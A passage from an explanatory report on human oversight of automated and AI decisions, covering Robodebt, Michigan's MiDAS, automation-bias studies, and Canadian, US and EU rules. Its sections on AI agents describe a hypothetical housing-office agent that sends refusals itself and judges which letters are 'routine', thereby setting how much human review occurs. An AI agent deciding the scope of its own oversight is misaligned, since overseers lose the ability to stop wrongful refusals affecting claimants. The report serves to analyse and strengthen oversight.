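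Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies, mostly online. It wrote to people telling them to explain the discrepancy themselves. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt. Most cases no longer had an officer making enquiries. The aim, in the inquiry's words, was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement". Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

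For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. She correctly declares an income of zero while on benefits. Her employer has reported $13,000 for the year, which the software averages over 26 fortnights to get $500 a fortnight. It therefore calculates that she failed to declare $500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. An officer who looked at her payslips would have seen the error at once. The method was also unlawful, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

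Employees of the department devised the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed to its development on 20 February 2015. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The wider package was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

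The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the submission, and that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission made no finding of corrupt conduct against the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, and did not refer anyone for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

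Robodebt is only partly a case of unintended automation. Officials chose to have fewer people check debts, but Cabinet, whose approval was supposed to make that choice legitimate, didn't know what the software would do in place of those people.

Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so it was foreseeable that most would receive a debt based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had such a debt. The department had gone from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week.

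Robodebt then continued, with 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). In total, the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. Some of them may have owed money, but averaged income couldn't establish that.

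Robodebt ran on simple fixed rules and involved no AI in the modern sense. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make such rules available for independent experts to examine. This would probably have exposed Robodebt's flaw, since anyone who had read the rules and understood casual work could have spotted it.

### MiDAS: a computer that decided who had committed fraud

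Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the law set penalties of 400%. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system decided most of these cases alone, without a member of staff judging whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people hadn't appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

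- The computer had decided 40,195 cases by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of them.
- The computer had started another 22,589 cases and passed them to an investigator. The agency reversed 44% of these.

(Many accounts give an error rate of 93%. That figure, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) for example, comes from an early batch of cases.)

The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't reliably measure the value of a human check, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. The cases it passed on may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the computer was wrong about the overpayment. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Comparing two databases can reveal an overpayment but not whether the person lied, which is usually easier to establish by asking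 them.

The 44% is arguably the more worrying figure, because a person had been involved in all of those cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) includes a partial count of the reversals in this group, which helps to explain the figure. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter and inferred that they were working in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same error. An investigator who started from the averaged wages would tend to reach the computer's conclusion. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get, so some of the reversals may reflect missing proof rather than innocence. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something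 new.

It is much less clear who decided to do without staff in Michigan than in Australia. Michigan introduced the system in 2013 under Governor Rick Snyder, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). In its account of its completed review, the agency does not name anyone who approved computer-only fraud findings. In the same account, Michelle Beebe, whom the state had brought in to lead the agency, said her approach was to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit". The agency had stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, and a legal settlement formalised the change in 2017.

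In both Robodebt and MiDAS, the agency began to treat a mismatch between two sets of records as the finding itself. A mismatch is a good reason to open a file, and Australian officers had used it that way for years.

### An agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through other software, such as email or a case-management system. Many offices would sensibly start by having the agent draft messages and a person send them. Suppose a housing office's agent writes refusal letters, and for three months an officer sends nearly all of them unchanged. Her manager then changes the settings so that the agent can send routine letters itself. This removes the only point at which a person could stop a refusal, though he thinks of it as saving some clicks. If the agent also judges which letters are routine, it now determines how much human review there will be.

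### Mapping a decision path

An organisation that wants to know which of its decisions are automated should trace how real cases were decided. Its written procedure won't show this, because practice can differ from it, as it did for the ICO's manager, who had been trained to review every score. Holmberg and colleagues divide a decision into four stages, each of which people or software can perform: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an outcome, and carrying the outcome out. These stages are a good structure for recording what people and software did in each case.

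1. *List every outcome a person can receive.* Include the ones that nobody thinks of as decisions, such as an application that expires or a file that stays at the bottom of the pile.
2. *Pull recent cases for each outcome.* Ten or so is enough to start. Make sure that rejections and dropped cases are among them, because approvals tend to get the most attention.
3. *Write down what happened at each of the four stages*, and who or what did it. Use logs, and sit beside a reviewer for a morning. If the log says "approved by J. Smith", find out whether J. Smith opened the file.
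4. *Mark every point where cases split up, and count the cases on each branch.* Look for cut-off scores, sort orders, filters and time limits. For the employer with 1,000 applicants, this is the step at which the 750 come to light.
5. *On each branch, find the last moment when a person could have changed the outcome.* Ask what she had in front of her then, and whether she met the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement.
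6. *Find out what happens if nobody does anything.* The reviewer may be on holiday, or the claimant may have moved house. Under Robodebt, silence led to a debt.
7. *Name the person who approved each automated step, and what they knew when they approved it.* If there is no such person, the automation is unintended, and someone with the authority to do so should either approve it properly or put the human step back.

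The map needs redoing when the number of cases jumps, when staff leave and nobody replaces them, when a software update changes the screen, or when an agent gets a new permission.

### Warning signs

Some signs are visible without a full map. Wagner proposes seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation, which cover the reviewer's time, qualifications, liability, support, information and authority, and whether she has to adapt to the system or it serves her. They are uneven as evidence. Heavy liability, for instance, proves little by itself, as surgeons have plenty of it and are still in control. Rare disagreement with the machine, another of his signs, is as ambiguous as any low override rate. The list below combines his more useful criteria with signs from the cases above:

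- Reviewers work from the top of a sorted list and seldom reach the end.
- The number of cases has grown much faster than the number of reviewers.
- Rejections go out in batches, or dozens carry the same timestamp.
- Agreeing with the system takes one click, while disagreeing takes a form.
- Reviewers see the system's summary but not the documents behind it.
- The reviewer would take the blame for a mistake but needs someone else's permission to correct it.
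- The business case for the software counts the reviewers' time as a saving.
- Staff use a score for something its provider never tested.
- A person who doesn't reply to a letter automatically gets the worse outcome.
- Managers describe the system as "only advisory" but can't produce a recent case in which someone rejected its advice.

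## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

A reviewer can have the file, the time and the authority to change a decision and still miss the error. Rules on human oversight assume that reviewers usually catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined whether the evidence supports that assumption. He collected 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cite evidence that oversight works. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

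Green's first finding is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

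Green also finds that human oversight policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it.

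Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. It would also have to provide experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, testing laypeople first and then the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

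Green briefly mentions a counterexample to this. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. It therefore matters what that office has that others lack. Overriding a score is also not always a mistake, since a pretrial risk score leaves out things a judge must weigh, though this hardly excuses treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

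Green's proposal also has a weakness. By default, he would have people decide alone until someone shows that the algorithm helps in that setting, except where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. But people deciding alone also make mistakes, and no agency has to run an experiment to justify letting them do so. His demand for evidence still seems right for a new system. He accepts that better design could improve oversight, but how much is, as he says, an empirical question.

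### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medicine has the clearest experiments, because researchers can often establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were all right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

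When the AI suggested the right grade for a mammogram, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When it suggested the wrong grade, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

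*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so they might have misread some of the 12 anyway.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot study from July 2026 in which ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, at least six weeks later, again with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the tool.

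False alarms did not cause the same harm. Among healthy images where the tool had marked something suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes psychologists' standard definitions of two kinds of error. People make an *omission error* when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a *commission error* when they follow wrong advice. With a false alarm, the reader at least knows where to look. A reviewer of benefit claims would similarly find it easier to question a wrong fraud warning than to notice a family the software should have flagged for extra help.

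In the third experiment, 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made while reading knee MRI scans with AI help were due to automation bias. This figure is often cited, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, uses it as an example of human oversight failing. The rest of the results are much more favorable to the clinicians.

In one study, each clinician looked for a torn ligament in the same 200 scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with AI. They made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with AI, and in 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when the AI was also wrong. In another 833 readings, the AI corrected a clinician's mistake.

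Based on the published breakdown, the AI alone would have been right about 90.9% of the time, so the clinicians with AI did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 77% to 67%, but they still caught about two-thirds of its errors. Even the 132 cases may overstate the harm, because people who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason.

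It isn't clear why these clinicians did so much better than the radiologists. The screen showed how confident the AI was, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. Both may have helped, and deciding whether a ligament is torn may also be easier than choosing a BI-RADS grade. The warning didn't solve the problem, though, because the clinicians were misled most when the AI's confidence was lowest. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they rely too much on a system is evidently a poor way to find out.

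### Checking what a language model writes

A language model may give its reviewer a page of text in which one sentence is wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how plausible wording, readers' mental shortcuts and the effort of checking help such errors get past reviewers. Fluent text seems likely to make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

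In the most relevant experiments, doctors receive advice that is sometimes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received error-free advice from a language model with doctors who received some erroneous advice. All of them had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model, so over-reliance can't be explained by doctors not knowing that models make mistakes or being required to use one. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk on four studies of doctors and language models, reports that the models can significantly improve diagnosis but that doctors remain vulnerable to automation bias when the models err. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since run a randomised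 trial of ways to reduce this bias.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals who received AI advice in simulated diagnoses. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below their baseline.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without one scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model could have done much better by relying on it more, at least on these cases. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may well be wider now.

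These results make it hard to give simple advice, because reviewers need to disagree with the AI in the right cases. Telling them to disagree more would have helped the doctors who received erroneous advice but hurt the ones in the 2024 trial.

The timing of the advice may also matter. In most of these trials, the doctor reads a finished case description. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested a system that made suggestions while doctors were still asking questions and forming their first ideas. This trial, too, found a sign of over-reliance. A suggestion at that stage could affect which questions the doctor asks, and so which facts she has when she checks the system's answer.

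Human review appears to work much better when doctors correct drafts of their own notes. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations and writes them up, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is presumably in large part because a doctor who was in the room can compare the draft with her memory of what the patient said. As in the mammography study, missing information is harder to spot than wrong information. Editing also took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes per note in one simulation.

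Some evidence from real clinics is encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilots in which language models drafted replies to patients. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received the chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. Researchers could do little better than guess when they tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received one.

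So these doctors weren't simply copying. But an edit may only change the tone of a message, and similar notes don't show whether anyone noticed the chatbot's mistakes. The doctors could equally have agreed with the chatbot already or paid it little attention.

### Recruiters who resisted the AI but still changed their choices

In hiring and lending, the reviewer may have prejudices that the system is supposed to correct, or the system may have biases that the reviewer is supposed to correct. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2023 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

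The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if the chosen person had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans.

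The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to ignore a system's advice *algorithm aversion* and contrast it with automation bias.

Yet while professionals deciding alone favoured women, those using the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

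The AI's bias affected these reviewers' choices even though they rejected its advice nearly half the time. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have wrongly concluded that they were judging independently.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so the experiment didn't test whether people can spot a hidden bias. Adding up numbers is also a poor substitute for a real job. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. Those answers probably do apply in real offices.

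People followed the system more readily in a University of Washington experiment, where they chose three of five candidates to interview, four of whom were equally qualified. Their decisions mirrored the bias in simulated AI suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They may have followed the AI because nothing in the files of equally good candidates gave them grounds to object.

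### Why people miss errors

One reason is *anchoring*, which means that people who see a suggested answer first tend to end up close to it. In the 2023 mammography experiment, when the AI suggested too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists had a bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, which fits with anchoring.

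Anchoring can also affect how much weight people give to different factors in a decision. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople unknowingly gave more weight to the risk of reoffending after seeing a risk score. A judge might therefore correct a wrong score and still give risk too much weight compared with, say, the defendant's family circumstances.

People also search less for evidence when a system has already given an answer. In the knee study, clinicians who weren't specialists spent 16.1 seconds on a scan without AI and 8.9 seconds with it. The specialists barely changed their pace, and they were also the hardest to mislead. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. People are more likely to accept an answer when it is hard to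 verify.

However, looking less can't be the whole explanation. Eye tracking in the 2026 mammography study showed that readers looked at 0.44 points per second on the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI, and spent 0.54 seconds on each point instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Readers probably looked at many of these cancers and mistook them for healthy tissue. If so, telling reviewers to look longer won't help much.

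People become less vigilant when errors are rare, as Bainbridge noted of plant operators. A reviewer who opens 300 files and finds nothing wrong also learns, reasonably, that opening files is seldom worthwhile. In his model of oversight, Bauer assumes that people's ability to step in declines when the system performs well. He doesn't measure the decline, and he runs a compliance firm, but the assumption is plausible. We can't tell from the experiments described here how fast this happens, because most of them contained many errors.

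These studies were also too short to show skills fading. Some indirect evidence on learning comes from recent work on language models, which, according to *Trusting the Tool*, finds that fluent help leaves people feeling that they understand a subject when they have learned the least. This matters most for new staff, who may never develop the skill if they have always had the system's answer in front of them, whereas experienced reviewers may lose it slowly.

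### What a reviewer adds as systems improve

A reviewer corrects some wrong outputs, but she also spoils some right ones. Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors (her catch rate) and wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct outputs. She then changes the overall accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *f*

In the knee study, the AI was right in 90.9% of readings. Clinicians caught about 67% of its errors and got about 0.66% of its correct readings wrong. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 cases if both clinician rates stayed the same while the AI improved.

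| System's accuracy | System's errors | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.9% | 910 | 610 | 60 | 550 |
| 95% | 500 | 335 | 63 | 272 |
| 99% | 100 | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 34 | 66 | −32 |

When the AI system is about 99% accurate, this fairly good reviewer does not improve the results, and above that she makes them slightly worse. The break-even point depends on rounded figures from one study, but she clearly helps less as the system becomes more accurate. The table probably overstates her benefit, because it assumes that she stays just as alert when there are 50 errors to find instead of 910.

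*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, tested systems that withhold their weaker predictions and leave those cases to a person. Withholding predictions helped more when the person was better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, showing all its predictions was preferable.

Even accurate systems may need reviewers. The table counts every error equally, but wrongly refusing someone housing support is usually worse than paying them for a month too long. If the only errors a reviewer introduces are granting claims that should have failed, an office might be willing to accept 66 of those errors to prevent 34 wrongful refusals.

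Automated systems also repeat the same error across many cases. An officer who had noticed the mistake in one Robodebt calculation could have exposed it in thousands of others.

Most importantly, a reviewer can still find facts that the system lacks, for example by phoning an employer. As systems improve, more of the reviewer's value comes from finding such facts and less from repeating the system's analysis.

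### Where laboratory tasks may mislead

The AI in these experiments is wrong much more often than a good system would be. Its suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test images in the 2023 mammography experiment and for 28 of the 60 cases in the 2026 one. With so few participants, researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them. But frequent errors may make people more wary, so catch rates may be lower in practice.

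Screening experiments also often include a larger share of sick patients than ordinary screening does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how this affects radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. Very few women in ordinary screening have cancer, and a radiologist who expects it in half the images is likely to read them differently from one who expects it in hardly any.

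Other differences would help real reviewers catch more errors than people in experiments do. The clinicians in the knee study couldn't examine the patients, and no patient suffered if they were wrong. The recruiters couldn't interview anyone. A caseworker who must defend her decision to the claimant may take more care, and she can ask for another document. But she may also have 60 more cases waiting, while people in experiments seldom have a backlog.

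For these reasons, a benefits office can't assume its reviewers will match the catch rate in any of these studies, but the more general results are safer to use. People catch some of a system's errors, and sometimes most of them, but they often do worse after seeing a wrong answer than they would have done alone. Experience reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Reviewers do best when they have something independent to compare the output with, such as a doctor's memory of the consultation. An office that relies on its reviewers to catch errors would need to test them on its own cases.

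## Deciding on purpose which decisions may be automated

An organisation that has mapped how it really makes decisions will often find some that software makes without anyone's approval. It can then choose whether to keep the software in that role. This takes five steps: grade the impact of the decision, list the possible arrangements, choose one, have a named person sign for it, and write down what will reopen the choice. (Green would also want experimental evidence that people can oversee the system.)

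The grade comes first because it determines how much care the other steps need. The EDPS advises more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high.

### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments grade a system with the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is in.

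| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | The system alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | The system alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
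| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The last column follows the amendments proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval for Levels I and II. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability among the improvements.

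According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist the officer who decides, so a department can't avoid the grading by having an officer make the final decision.

Because the score is a sum of points, a system can have a severe effect on people and still get a low total. The questions about the decision and its impact carry at most 60 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II, so it could refuse people without an officer's involvement. This extreme case is unlikely because real systems pick up points elsewhere, for instance for using personal data.

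Precautions can lower the level too. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points (56%, Level III) would drop to about 81 (48%, Level II), and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The precautions include consultation, privacy measures and audit trails. These are worth having, but they don't show that the software can decide a claim without a person.

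The rule for unknown answers is worse, because a department that doesn't know an answer picks the option with the lowest score. A department that never investigated a risk can therefore get a lower risk grade than one that looked and found a problem. An office that borrows the questionnaire should score unknown risks as high. It could also require a human decision whenever a wrong outcome would be severe and hard to reverse, whatever the total score.

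### High-impact AI in US agencies

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 defines a single category, high-impact AI, as AI whose output is a principal basis for a serious decision. It presumes that 15 kinds of use qualify, including deciding on federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the explanation.

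High-impact uses require seven minimum practices, including testing before launch, an impact assessment and human oversight. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This rule is useful because nobody has to prove harm before the agency stops.

The chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The second ground is broad, and the officer who applies it also has a duty to promote AI adoption, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an unofficial copy of the memorandum. Scrutiny of waivers therefore depends largely on whether anyone reads the published summaries.

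Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should follow the minimum practices where practicable. OMB doesn't define "limited", so an agency would be wise to write an end date into the certificate.

The memorandum doesn't cover software that follows only rules written by people, so it wouldn't apply to a scheme like Robodebt. Canada's directive covers such software, which seems wiser because a wrong refusal does the same harm however simple the program that made it.

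### The EU's high-risk list and its exemption

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3), as the EU adopted it in 2024, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must do at least one of the following:

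- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's marks becoming harsher, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

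The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a recruitment tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and gives the hiring manager a shortlist of ten, all of whom he invites to interview. Scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling, so the tool would be high-risk even if the provider called its work preparatory because the manager sends the invitations. It would also be high-risk if he read all 500 CVs.

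The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, but it can only judge the use it intends. If an office buys software to sort claims by topic and then uses the topics to decide which claims to refuse, the provider's reasons no longer apply. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

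Under any of these schemes, an office should grade each decision as if the system acted alone. The grade is supposed to determine how much review a decision needs, so lowering it because a person will review the decision would be circular.

### Choosing between five arrangements

| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Officers can ask about things that no form covers | Slow and costly, and two officers may treat the same case differently |
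| Advice only | A person weighs the advice against facts the system lacks | She may anchor on the advice, and it may save little time |
| Approval of each case | A person can stop an error before it takes effect | Becomes a rubber stamp if there are too many cases |
| Two reviewers | An error has to get past both | Takes about twice the staff time, and each may rely on the other |
| Full automation with safeguards | Fast, cheap and consistent | Repeats an error in every similar case until someone notices |

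The office needs to know how well its staff decide without AI before it can compare these. In the knee study, clinicians working alone were wrong about one time in eight. An office can roughly estimate its own error rate by having two officers separately decide the same 100 old files. If they disagree on 20 files, and each file has one right answer, then at least 20 of their 200 decisions were wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because both officers may have made the same mistake on other files. OMB requires a similar comparison in an agency's impact assessment, which must weigh the benefits of AI against the existing process and consider the effects of not using AI.

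High human error is a reason to consider AI, but some decisions are still unsuitable for it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* argues that the more a decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition, the less suited it is to an algorithm alone. It also warns that asking whether the review is meaningful can distract people from asking whether the decision itself is ethical. For example, if an office shouldn't be ranking families by how likely they are to neglect their children, a better reviewer won't make the ranking ethical.

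Full automation can be better than an approval step that nobody has time for, because an office that automates openly at least knows that it needs the safeguards the law requires for the people affected. But it can't leave all the checking to appeals. In Michigan, nobody had appealed the computer-only fraud findings that the agency later reversed.

A useful compromise is to automate only the outcome that does the applicant less harm. Suppose one reviewer has 35 hours a week for 400 claims. If she reviews every claim, she has about five minutes for each. If the system automatically grants 300 straightforward claims, she has 21 minutes for each of the other 100, which include all the possible refusals. The automatic grants are still solely automated decisions, so an EU office would need a legal basis for them under Article 22.

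Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) limits automation to different degrees depending on the application. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that software gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations. For most visas and permits, it can approve only the applicant's eligibility, and an officer does the rest. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that no automated system can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

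### Two people to confirm a face

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires two reviewers to verify each match separately. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Suppose a stadium's system flags a visitor as a banned fan, and two people check the match. If each catches two-thirds of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only one false match in nine gets past both. In practice the gain from a second checker will be smaller, because both look at the same two photographs and may be misled by the same features. The gain may be smaller still if the second checker can see the first one's answer, which is presumably why the Act requires them to check "separately".

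The second check causes more true matches to be missed. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they reject almost 10%. This is acceptable when the stadium might otherwise throw out an innocent visitor, but harder to accept in a search for a missing child.

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt from the double check, but only where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff. The exception is still large, since police and border agencies have some of the strongest reasons to use these systems, and a wrong match there can lead to an arrest.

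### What an agent may do alone

An AI agent takes many different actions, so grading the agent as a whole isn't enough. Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agentic AI advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, for example when it is high-stakes or irreversible. A housing office could apply this as follows:

| Action | Can the office undo it? | Permission |
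|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and payroll record | Nothing to undo | Agent alone |
| Ask for a missing payslip | Mostly | Agent alone, if silence doesn't end the claim |
| Draft a refusal | Yes | Agent alone |
| Send a refusal | Only partly, as the claimant may already have given up her flat | Officer approves |
| Change the bank account for payments | Perhaps not, once money has gone out | Officer approves |
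| Close a file after no reply | Only partly | Officer approves |

The office has to draw up this list itself, not let the agent judge which refusals are routine. The agent's access rights should also enforce the limits, since an agent without permission to send refusals can't send one by misreading an instruction. Totals need limits too, because a hundred small payments can do as much damage as one large one.

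Requiring a person to approve every action would be a mistake, because an officer who has to confirm 200 harmless file searches a day will soon confirm the refusal among them without checking it. Requiring approval is also impracticable when it would come too late, as in OMB's example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still decide how to oversee such a system.

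### What reopens the decision

A signed choice covers the system and the working conditions at the time. OMB calls a change a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become misleading. This includes changes to the conditions in which people use the AI, so cutting the number of reviewers could count even if the software stays the same. An office can make the test easier to apply by listing the changes that require a fresh decision:

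- *A new threshold.* Raising a pass mark from 60 to 65 may look like a small adjustment, but it can double the number of refusals.
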